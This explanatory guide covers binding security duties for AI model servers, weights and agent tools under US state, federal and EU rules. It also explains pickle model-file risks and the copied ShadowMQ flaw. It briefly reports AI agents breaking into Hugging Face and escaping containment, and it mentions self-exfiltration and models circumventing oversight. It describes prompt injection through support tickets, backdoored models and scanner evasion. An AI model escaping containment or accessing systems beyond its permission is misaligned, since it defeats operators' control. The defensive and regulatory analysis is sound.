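# Mandatory security requirements for AI model servers, stored weights and agent tools

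## What must be secured, and what makes a security duty binding

Security requirements for AI systems are rules on how an operator must protect the computers that run a model, the model itself and the tools through which the model acts. Most of these rules come from ordinary computer security, because models run on networked computers. A smaller, newer group of rules deals specifically with AI, especially the protection of model weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

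The numbers from here on describe an invented company, called the example service. It operates a public gateway, twenty inference servers (machines and software that load the weights and answer requests), a weight store that holds the weights when no server has them loaded, and an agent runtime with a tool server. The company trained its own model and keeps the weights secret. The model has one trillion parameters, which take up one terabyte at one byte each. It uses 50 billion of these parameters for each token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word. The company trained the model on 15 trillion tokens. Its customers include one US federal agency and others in the European Union.

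### One request, from gateway to answer

Suppose a customer's employee asks the service to read yesterday's support tickets and open a repair order for each unresolved one. The request arrives at the gateway, which checks the customer's access key, counts usage for billing and passes the text on. An attacker who controls the gateway can read what every customer sends and receives, and can collect their access keys and use their computing time.

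The gateway sends the request to one of the inference servers. Each server fetched a full copy of the weights from the weight store when it started, so the company has twenty-one copies to protect. An intruder who can run programs on an inference server can read the customers' text in its memory, use its expensive processors, and copy the weights. An intruder who breaks into the weight store can copy the same file without touching a server. The intruder can also replace the stored file with an altered one, which is harder to notice, and every server will load the altered file at its next restart.

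The model can only produce text, so it gets yesterday's tickets by writing a structured request for them. The agent runtime, which is ordinary software, recognises the request and passes it to the tool server, which logs in to the customer's ticket system with stored credentials. The tickets go back to the model, the model then writes a request for the repair orders, and the process repeats until the job is done. An attacker who stole those credentials could do whatever the agent is allowed to do inside the customer's systems. An attacker may not need to steal them, because strangers write support tickets, and a sentence planted in one can steer the agent even if no program has a flaw. Agents can also misbehave without an attacker, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

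The answer then leaves through the gateway. A 500-word answer takes up about three kilobytes, and the weights are more than 300 million times larger. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counted the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender, since copying terabytes of data is easier to notice or stop. Its other technical assumption, that customers expect the model to be online at all hours, favours the attacker because it limits how far an operator can isolate the weights.

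RAND singled out the weights because they hold the result of the data, algorithms and computing power used in training. It cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief also needs its architecture (the arrangement of the network), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Those prices are from 2024, but the argument holds as long as running a model costs far less than training one.

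None of this applies to weights that a developer has published, because anyone can get another copy. If the example service used an open model, it would still have servers and tools to secure, but its weight store would need protection mainly against tampering.

### Flaws, repairs and limits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. Publicly catalogued software flaws have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that suppliers, operators and inspectors can be sure they mean the same flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a shorter list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), which are flaws that attackers have already used. A weight store left open to the internet is also a vulnerability, but it will have no CVE number because the mistake is the operator's own, so a rule limited to CVEs would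 not cover it.

Suppose the software on the twenty inference servers has a flaw that lets a specially built request run commands. Installing the corrected version on all twenty is remediation, because it removes the flaw. Configuring the gateway to reject such requests is mitigation, which makes the flaw harder to exploit until somebody finds a way to reach the servers without going through the gateway. A requirement that operators "address" vulnerabilities does not specify whether mitigation is enough.

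Sandboxes and egress controls are meant to limit the damage after something has gone wrong. A sandbox is an environment meant to keep a program or agent from reaching anything outside it. The example service would use one to run code written by its agents. Egress control limits where data leaving a network may go and how much may leave. If the inference servers can send data only to the gateway, and only in small amounts, an intruder who wants to take a terabyte from those servers cannot do so quickly.

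### Four ways a duty becomes binding

A security duty is binding when someone other than the operator can impose a consequence for breaching it. Good practice often involves the same actions, but without that consequence. An operator can come under a binding duty in four ways.

Statute is the most familiar source of a binding security duty. A legislature writes the duty and the penalty, and an authority or a court applies them. Nobody has to notify the company first, so the example service can breach a European or US state law that the company's staff have never read.

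An authority's order is narrower and faster. It addresses particular recipients and needs a power that a statute has already granted. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), which sets priorities for security updates, is a Binding Operational Directive, which CISA defines as a "compulsory direction" to federal executive departments and agencies. According to CISA's announcement, agencies must rank repairs by risk, considering KEV status and whether the machine is publicly exposed. In some cases they must also check whether an attacker got in before the repair. The directive doesn't bind other organisations, but CISA's acting director "strongly encourages" them to adopt similar practices, according to Inside Privacy. An order can also address a single company. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control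 bureau directed the developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Contracts and certifications impose security duties on companies that no law or order addresses. CISA's directive binds the example service's federal customer but does not name the service. If the agency copies the directive's terms into its contract, the company must meet them or lose the contract. Certification works similarly. An outside assessor checks the company against a published standard, customers require the certificate, and the company loses business if the assessor withdraws it.

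In the fourth way, the company writes the duty itself. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois have since copied it. If a law also requires developers to follow their published frameworks, an authority can enforce a commitment such as "two employees must approve any export of the weights." Legislators then don't have to guess at technical details, but developers have an incentive to make few, vague commitments so that they are less likely to breach them.

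### Executive Order 14409 and its voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains both binding and voluntary measures. Section 2(c) gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives for civilian federal systems, and BOD 26-04 followed on 10 June.

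Section 3 covers AI developers, whose participation is voluntary. Agencies were to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

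The administration finished the detailed framework in August and kept it secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), relying on unnamed sources, reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who had access and limits on employees' use. A binding rule might contain similar measures to protect weights, but a developer can avoid these by not taking part. The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covers. The example service would therefore have to ask whether its model qualifies, because it cannot tell from public documents.

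Some observers dispute the word "voluntary". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) points to the order against Anthropic, which came ten days after the president had disclaimed licensing. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and did not release it broadly until the administration approved it in July. A law-firm analysis on Mondaq (2026) also expected participation to be nearly mandatory in practice, because staying out would harm a company's reputation and risk national security scrutiny.

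The pressure looks real, but it doesn't make the review binding, and there is no published penalty for declining it. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, noted that the no-licensing clause does not address export controls. Commerce's order against Anthropic rested on export-control powers and bound the company from the day it arrived. A compliance officer at the example service should treat an export-control order as an obligation and the review as a business decision that carries political risk.

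### Whether voluntary schemes can work

One argument for a voluntary scheme is that the president lacked the authority to impose a mandatory one. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software company Black Duck, in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, called it "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". Just Security agrees that a permit scheme would need an existing statute or a new one, and that courts would quickly block an attempt without either. This explains why the order set up a voluntary scheme, but it gives Congress no reason to settle for one.

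Victoria Espinel, who heads the software industry's trade association, praised the order's phased approach in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) for prioritizing critical infrastructure and early repair. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that early access may help agencies find vulnerabilities and routes to abuse sooner. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that any mandatory regime would need a government benchmark for dangerous capability, and that the order creates one.

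The James Madison Institute worries that if a government must approve each model before its developer can earn money from it, officials can demand concessions unrelated to safety. This is a serious objection to licensing but a much weaker one to most of the duties on servers, weights and tools. For example, a rule that operators must repair a known exploited vulnerability within a fixed number of days requires no one's permission and leaves officials little to bargain with. Keeping criteria secret doesn't remove the risk of such demands. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, complained that nobody outside the process would learn the logic behind its outcomes.

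The Congressional Research Service warned that voluntary schemes could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short. The Brennan Center pointed out that even a developer that takes part can apparently release its model over the government's objections. After several AI agents escaped their containment in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI judged that voluntary incident reports from companies "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting backed by powers to investigate. OpenAI also wants binding national rules, including compulsory tests before release, though The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that such tests would favour large, well-funded companies.

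Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, takes a position between the two camps in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. She argues that voluntary programmes can work, but only with real accountability. Her example is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately so that the maker can repair it before it becomes public. The practice matured once companies added intake channels, timelines and safe-harbour terms protecting researchers who followed the rules. The order also provides a channel and a 30-day limit, but the limit binds the government, and nothing in the order requires a developer to repair what the reviewers find.

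A later scheme, a voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with the president on 29 September 2026, goes somewhat further. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. By December the accord had deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists: an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and a first board review that the companies "will aim" to hold by the same day. An external auditor improves accountability, although each company hires its own. Missing a deadline does not by itself breach any law, but it may still harm the company. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against their legal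 obligations and what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. State attorneys general enforce consumer-protection law, under which a broken public promise about security can become evidence of deception.

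## Finding out which existing rules apply to an operator

No public register lists an AI operator's security duties, so a compliance officer has to work them out from facts about the company. Five questions settle most of it:

1. How many arithmetic operations did the company spend on training its model? Extra EU duties begin at 10^25 operations, and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois begin at 10^26.
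2. How much revenue did the company and its affiliates have in the last calendar year? Above $500 million, the three state laws add a duty concerning model weights.
3. Where does the company develop, offer or run the model?
4. Who buys from it? Some customers have to pass their own security duties on to suppliers.
5. What does it sell? The EU has separate laws for hosted services, for software that customers install and for AI systems in sensitive uses.

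A company that falls below one threshold still has to answer the other questions. No rule written specifically for model weights applies to the example service, but other rules apply to its servers, several of them through its customers.

### Counting training compute

Legislators wanted a measure that a developer can calculate before anyone has tested the model. They chose training compute, the number of operations spent on training. For each token, training takes about six operations for every parameter the model uses: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For the example service, with 50 billion parameters in use per token and 15 trillion training tokens, that gives:

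6 × 50 billion × 15 trillion = 4.5 × 10^24 operations

This is less than half of the EU threshold and less than a twentieth of the states' threshold. An easy mistake is to use all one trillion of the model's parameters, which gives 9 × 10^25 and wrongly puts the company far over the EU threshold and close to the states' threshold.

The estimate covers only the original training run. California's definition, in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), also includes the operations used in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York and Illinois use the same wording, and the EU also uses a cumulative count. The example service should therefore keep a running total. Another 5.5 × 10^24 operations, somewhat more than the original run, would bring its model to the EU threshold.

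A company that only hosts another developer's model does not count the compute used to train it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only use, license or host other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. The rule is less clear for a company that uses a small amount of compute to fine-tune a model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The California and New York definitions cover a person who "has used, or intends to use" computing power at the threshold, so the better reading is that the company counts only its own operations. The words "intends to use" also cover a developer that is partway through its first large training run.

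Compute is a rough measure of danger. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, but it set a high compute threshold to avoid burdening those companies. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. A company close to the threshold should therefore repeat the calculation each year.

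### Weight security in California, New York and Illinois

A company that passes 10^26 operations is a frontier developer in all three states, but the weight-security duty also depends on revenue. Only a large frontier developer, which had more than $500 million in gross revenue with its affiliates in the preceding calendar year, must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has $200 million in gross revenue must publish a short transparency report covering matters such as the model's release date and intended uses, but it need not describe how it guards the weights.

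The framework must cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether the threat comes from inside or outside the company. The same clause appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). None of the three laws defines "unreleased". It most naturally means weights that the developer has not published, including those of a model that customers already use through a gateway. But a developer could argue that it covers only the weights of models that have not launched. A new rule that copies the clause would be clearer if it said "unpublished" instead.

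The clause covers only weights. No item in the required framework mentions inference servers or agent tooling. The closest item requires the developer to describe how it manages risks from its internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
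| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework must do | describe how the developer "approaches" weight security | describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it | describe how the developer "approaches" it |
| Filing before operating in the state | none | disclosure statement, renewed every two years | disclosure statement, renewed every year |

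National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) confirms that California's framework duty is already in effect; the provisions that start in 2027 mostly concern reports by state bodies. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* states, but section 10 delays the framework duty by another year. During 2027, a large frontier developer in Illinois must therefore file its disclosure statement but does not yet have to describe its weight security to the state.

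New York's law causes more confusion because different versions are in circulation. The governor signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the original article. An early print of the bill from the New York State Senate, S. 6953-A, would have required large developers to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" that also reduced the risk from sophisticated attackers. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it measured developers' size by their spending on compute, with no revenue test. None of these provisions is in the amended law, so a checklist that still includes a "reasonable" standard for New York is based on a superseded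 text.

Whether New York's law applies also depends on location. Section 1425 covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it applies to a company that trains a frontier model there for its own use, even if nobody in the state can buy access. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the law more narrowly, as applying to developers who make their models available in New York. California's definitions of the two kinds of developer include no location requirement.

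### The EU duty to protect the most capable models

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. That infrastructure includes the inference servers and the weight store, so the duty is broader than the American weight clause. The duty applies to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. There is no revenue threshold, so the start-up with $200 million in revenue would have to meet the duty in full.

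"Adequate" is vague, and the Act lets providers rely on a Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by the evaluation organisation METR, sets out the main provisions. Measure 6.1 of the Code's security chapter requires signatories to set a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers their protections should stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". Insider threats include self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. Measure 6.2 requires protections good enough to meet the goal. The list doesn't name foreign intelligence services, so whether a company must plan for one depends on what it should expect given its model's current and future capabilities.

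OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's security chapter. Meta declined and must prove compliance in another way. Under EU guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, companies that have not signed the Code may also receive more requests for information. The Code has applied to signatories since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026.

The 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider above it can try to persuade the European AI Office that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below it, using criteria that include having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The example service should therefore track its European customer numbers as well as its compute. Without a designation, it has only the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models, such as providing technical documentation and having a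 copyright policy. None of these duties requires a security measure.

### Required controls and required descriptions

Article 55 requires providers to have adequate protection, so a provider without it is in breach regardless of what it has published. The state laws require developers to describe their controls and then do what they have described.

Suppose a large developer writes in its framework that only employees with a business need may read the weights, and then follows that rule. An investigator in California would compare the company's practice with its promise and find no breach. A European official could still find the protection inadequate because one malicious employee with a business need could copy all the weights.

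A developer can satisfy a description rule by saying little, although New York's demand for detail makes this harder. All three states also let developers redact details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, and details of weight protection are obvious candidates. The EU's requirement of "adequate" protection gives outsiders nothing to check, and a company can't be sure what is adequate until an authority gives its view. A developer that sells in both the EU and these states must provide the level of protection EU law requires and, under the state laws, publish some account of how it does so.

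The remaining rules that follow, apart from the export-control order, all require controls.

### High-risk systems, installed software and hosted services in the EU

Some EU security duties depend on what an AI system is for, regardless of the compute behind it. Article 15 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that score applicants for credit or sort job applications. These must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Their security measures must, where appropriate, address attacks specific to AI, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model fail. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses like credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate,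 such as medical devices.

The duty falls on the provider of the high-risk system. If a European bank builds a credit-scoring tool on the example service's model and puts the tool into use under its own name, the bank is the provider. But the bank needs information about the model to show that the tool resists attack, and Article 25 requires a written agreement under which suppliers give such providers the information and technical access they need. Article 15 will therefore affect the company through contract terms and a long questionnaire from the bank.

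The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies place on the EU market. Manufacturers must supply them "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and fix later flaws through security updates. The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and its main requirements begin on 11 December 2027.

Whether this act covers a hosted AI service depends on whether the customer receives a product. The example service's customers send requests to the gateway from their own software, so the company places no product on the market and the act does not apply. If the company then released a desktop program that let employees question the model about files on their laptops, that program would be a product. The act also counts "remote data processing" as part of the product if the manufacturer designs it or has others design it, and the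 product needs it to perform one of its functions. The program would need the model to answer questions, so the gateway and inference servers would probably become part of the regulated product, even though neither had changed.

A purely hosted service is more likely to fall under NIS2, a directive on network and information system security. It binds companies in listed sectors through national laws, which member states had to apply from 18 October 2024, although many were late. It generally covers companies with at least 50 employees, and smaller ones if their turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Cloud computing is a listed sector, though AI is not, and the directive's definition of a cloud service includes software that customers use over the internet. If the example service is large enough, it should assume that it must take "appropriate and proportionate technical, operational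 and organisational measures" to manage its security risks. These cover every system the company uses to provide the service, including the weight store, so NIS2 may be the only statute that directly obliges the company to protect its weights, even though it doesn't mention them.

NIS2 also affects the company indirectly, through its customers. A hospital or energy company covered by the directive must manage the security risks in its supply chain, so it will put security terms into its contract with the example service.

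### Federal agencies and their cloud suppliers

The US federal government's rules for its own systems also affect its suppliers. CISA's BOD 26-04 applies to civilian agencies, so the operator of the example service should first find out which agency it is supplying. Defence and intelligence systems are outside CISA's directives and have their own rules.

A civilian customer had until 7 December 2026 to adopt the directive's repair deadlines. Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains that the directive does not apply to contractors, but that CISA told agencies to review their contracts so that any contractor supporting or operating an agency system can ensure the agency's compliance. Wiley expects contracting officers to write the requirements into statements of work, so the example service should look for them there. The firm also worries that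 people will mistake the directive for a repair schedule that every organisation must follow.

The cloud services that agencies use generally also need certification under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). By statute, FedRAMP is a "standardized, reusable approach to security assessment and authorization" for cloud services that handle unclassified government information. An assessor checks the service against a government list of controls, and other agencies can reuse the result. Wiley thinks FedRAMP may later adopt the directive's requirements.

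The machines these duties cover depend on how the example service is set up. If it handles the agency's requests on the same twenty inference servers as everyone else's, the agency's terms cover all twenty and the gateway in front of them. If it sets aside two servers and a separate gateway for the agency, it can confine most of the terms to those machines. But each of the other eighteen servers would still hold a full copy of the same weights, which an intruder could steal from there, and the federal terms would not have required the company to protect that copy.

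### The June 2026 export-control order

A company can check in advance whether it meets a statute's definitions, but no such check was possible for the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular item, without first publishing a general rule. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a congressional letter of 18 June from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the authority for the order.

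Anthropic's account of the order differs slightly from the order's wording. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as saying "you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer within a country. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. For a company that had no licence yet, both had the same effect. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export".

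Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. A Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says the letter noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Both accounts can be accurate if the letter named a risk without giving evidence for it.

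The department lifted the order in two stages. On 26 June it dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It revoked the rest on 30 June, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. In return, Anthropic had agreed "to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models", according to a letter from Lutnick quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The department could send another letter if it decided that Anthropic had broken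 this promise.

The order controlled who could use the models, but a company would obey it with ordinary security measures. The example service would need to know the nationality of every person who sends requests through its gateway and every employee who can log in to the weight store or an inference server. Without those records, it would have to switch the model off. Anthropic's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, so a company should decide beforehand who has the authority to switch a model off and who can be reached to do it.

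### Three operators compared

The five questions give very different results for different operators. In the table below, the large frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, has more than $500 million in revenue and sells in the United States and the EU. The hospital is in the EU, runs a downloaded open model on its own servers and has built a tool on it that helps prioritise emergency patients.

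| Rule | Large frontier developer | Example service | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| State weight-security clauses | Yes | No, too little compute | No, it trained no model |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | No, unless the Commission designates the model | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | If it provides a high-risk system | Through customers that do | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | For software that customers install | No, while it only hosts | No, it sells no product |
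| NIS2 | Probably, as a cloud provider | Probably, if large enough; also through customers | Yes, as a healthcare provider |
| BOD 26-04 and FedRAMP | Through federal contracts | Through its federal customer | No |

The hospital built its triage tool on an open model, so it has no secret weights to protect. But emergency triage is a high-risk use under the AI Act, and by putting its own tool into service the hospital becomes the provider and must meet the Article 15 requirements. If it bought a finished tool, the seller would have to meet them, and the hospital would have the lighter duties of a user, such as following the instructions and assigning staff to oversee the tool. Article 15 would not apply if the hospital used the open model only to summarise minutes of staff meetings.

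Fewer rules would apply to an American hospital with the same tool. The frontier laws and the EU laws would not apply, but the Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, would still require the hospital to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient records, including any that pass through the model. A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs is part of a civilian agency, so BOD 26-04 would also bind it directly. That hospital would have firmer deadlines for repairing its inference server than any state frontier law sets for the laboratory that trained the model.

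## Reviewing code, dependencies and model files before release

Repair deadlines apply to software that is already running. An operator can catch some flaws earlier with a release gate, a set of checks that new software or a new model must pass before it goes onto the operator's servers. If a check fails, the operator holds the release until someone fixes the problem or a named person accepts the risk in writing.

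### Six checks and the evidence they leave

The review starts when an engineer proposes a code change and a second engineer reads it. Engineers tend to miss their own mistakes because they see what they meant to write. Without a second person, an intruder would also need only one stolen account to add a flaw on purpose. The company's code system records who proposed the change, who approved it and what they wrote to each other. An inspector can check that the two names differ, but an approval without comments doesn't show that the reviewer read the change.

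Next, analysis programs search the code for dangerous patterns, such as a password left in the text or a command built from untrusted input. They find only patterns that somebody has written a rule for. They list their findings, and the company adds what it did about each one.

Most of the software on an inference server comes from outside the company, so the third check covers dependencies, the packages that a program needs to run. A tool lists every package and its version in a "software bill of materials" and looks each one up in databases of publicly known vulnerabilities (CVEs). The company keeps the list and the dated result. The date matters because new flaws can be found in a package after it was checked, which is why operators also scan after release.

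The fourth check covers model files, because some can run code when a server loads them. The company records each file's origin, format and scan result.

The fifth step is signing the release, which lets servers detect any changes made after the earlier checks. The build system calculates a hash, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Before loading the file, each server recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. The signature stays with the file, and the server logs the result of its check.

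Finally, a person responsible for releases looks at the results and approves or refuses the release. The record should include that person's name, the time, any exceptions and the hash of the reviewed version. Without the hash, an engineer could get approval for one version and install another.

### Model files that can run code

Model weights are only numbers, but loading them can run malicious code if they are saved in pickle, a common Python format for storing data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and Python follows them when it loads the file. Whoever made the file can add other instructions, which run with the server's permissions before the model answers any requests. A code reviewer won't see them because the file isn't readable text, and the dependency check will usually miss them because a malicious model file rarely has a CVE.

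One defence against malicious code in model files is the SafeTensors format. A SafeTensors file contains the model's weights and a description of how to arrange them, so opening it does not run any code its maker added. But the format cannot show whether somebody changed the weights. An attacker could retrain a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase, then save it as a valid SafeTensors file.

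Old pickle files also remain in use. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a study of Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, in which monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising. People who convert a model to SafeTensors often leave the pickle copy beside it, and a server that accepts both formats may load the pickle copy instead.

File scanners search a pickle for suspicious instructions without running it. They catch crude attacks, but attackers can hide instructions in too many ways for a scanner's makers to anticipate them all. *PickleBall* presents two models with hidden backdoors that got past two leading scanners. *DITTO* (2026) presents seven test files that existing scanners missed, all of which ran their harmless code when opened. These results show that a clean scan does not prove a file is safe, but they don't show how often scanners miss ordinary malicious files,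 because experts designed the test files to defeat scanners.

A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since the key's holder signed it. At the example service, checking the signature would reveal that an intruder had swapped the stored weights. It does not show that the file was safe when it was signed, so a company that signs a malicious download will still load it. An intruder could also restore an old signed version with known problems undetected, unless the servers check which version they should be running.

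An operator should store its own weights in a safer format than pickle and sign them. If an outside model exists only as a pickle, engineers can scan it, open it once in a sandbox, convert it, delete the original and sign the converted file. These steps greatly reduce the harm if the scanner makes a mistake.

### How one flaw spread between inference frameworks

In 2024, researchers at Oligo, a company that sells software for detecting attacks, examined Llama Stack, Meta's framework for running its Llama models. It accepted messages from the network without checking who had sent them, and unpacked them with pickle. Anyone who could reach that connection could therefore run programs on the machine. After Meta repaired the flaw, the researchers looked at other inference frameworks and found nearly the same code. Lumelsky (2025), in *ShadowMQ*, named the pattern and listed the responses:

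| Framework | CVE | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default in May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that messages are genuine in May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle in June 2025 |
| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete fixes |
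| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None listed | No fix |

The flaw spread because programmers copied files from one project to another. SGLang's vulnerable file begins "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang. Lumelsky gives less detail about how the pattern reached NVIDIA. Programmers there may have chosen the same function because it was convenient, and the function's documentation rarely warns of the danger.

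The dependency check would have missed the copies because it compares package names and versions with CVEs, and a file copied from vLLM into SGLang does not appear as a package. A human reviewer might have noticed the header and looked up the original vLLM file, but there was no public warning about that file before May 2025. Until then, the reviewer would have had to recognise the danger from the code itself.

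Automated analysis had the best chance of catching the copies because the pattern is short and easy to describe. A rule that flags any program unpacking pickle data from the network should have caught them. Other projects could have written that rule after Meta's fix in October 2024, seven months before Oligo disclosed the vLLM flaw. A company should also treat a copied file as a dependency and record its source and version, so that it can find its own copy when the original gets a CVE.

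Severity ratings would have been a poor guide to which releases to block. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. A gate that stops only "critical" flaws, usually those scoring 9 or more, would block the release under the higher score but not the lower.

### Three existing rules on release

Contracts with banks and card networks require businesses that handle card payments to follow PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard. It could cover the example service's billing system, and the inference servers too if card numbers passed through them. Under requirement 6.2.3, reproduced in WithPCI's *Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released into production*, companies must review custom software before release "to identify and correct potential coding vulnerabilities", and must also make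 the corrections before release.

PCI DSS requirement 6.2.3.1 applies when a company manually reviews bespoke and custom software. According to WithPCI's *If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not have written the code, and management must approve the change. Anyone formally responsible for releases counts as management, according to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, provided that this person neither wrote nor reviewed the change. A small company therefore needs three people, but none has to be an executive.

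The extra conditions on independence and management approval apply only "if" the review is manual. As worded, a company that replaces its human reviewers with an AI tool no longer has to meet them. A new rule could avoid this gap by requiring a second person and a named approver for every release, whatever tools the company uses.

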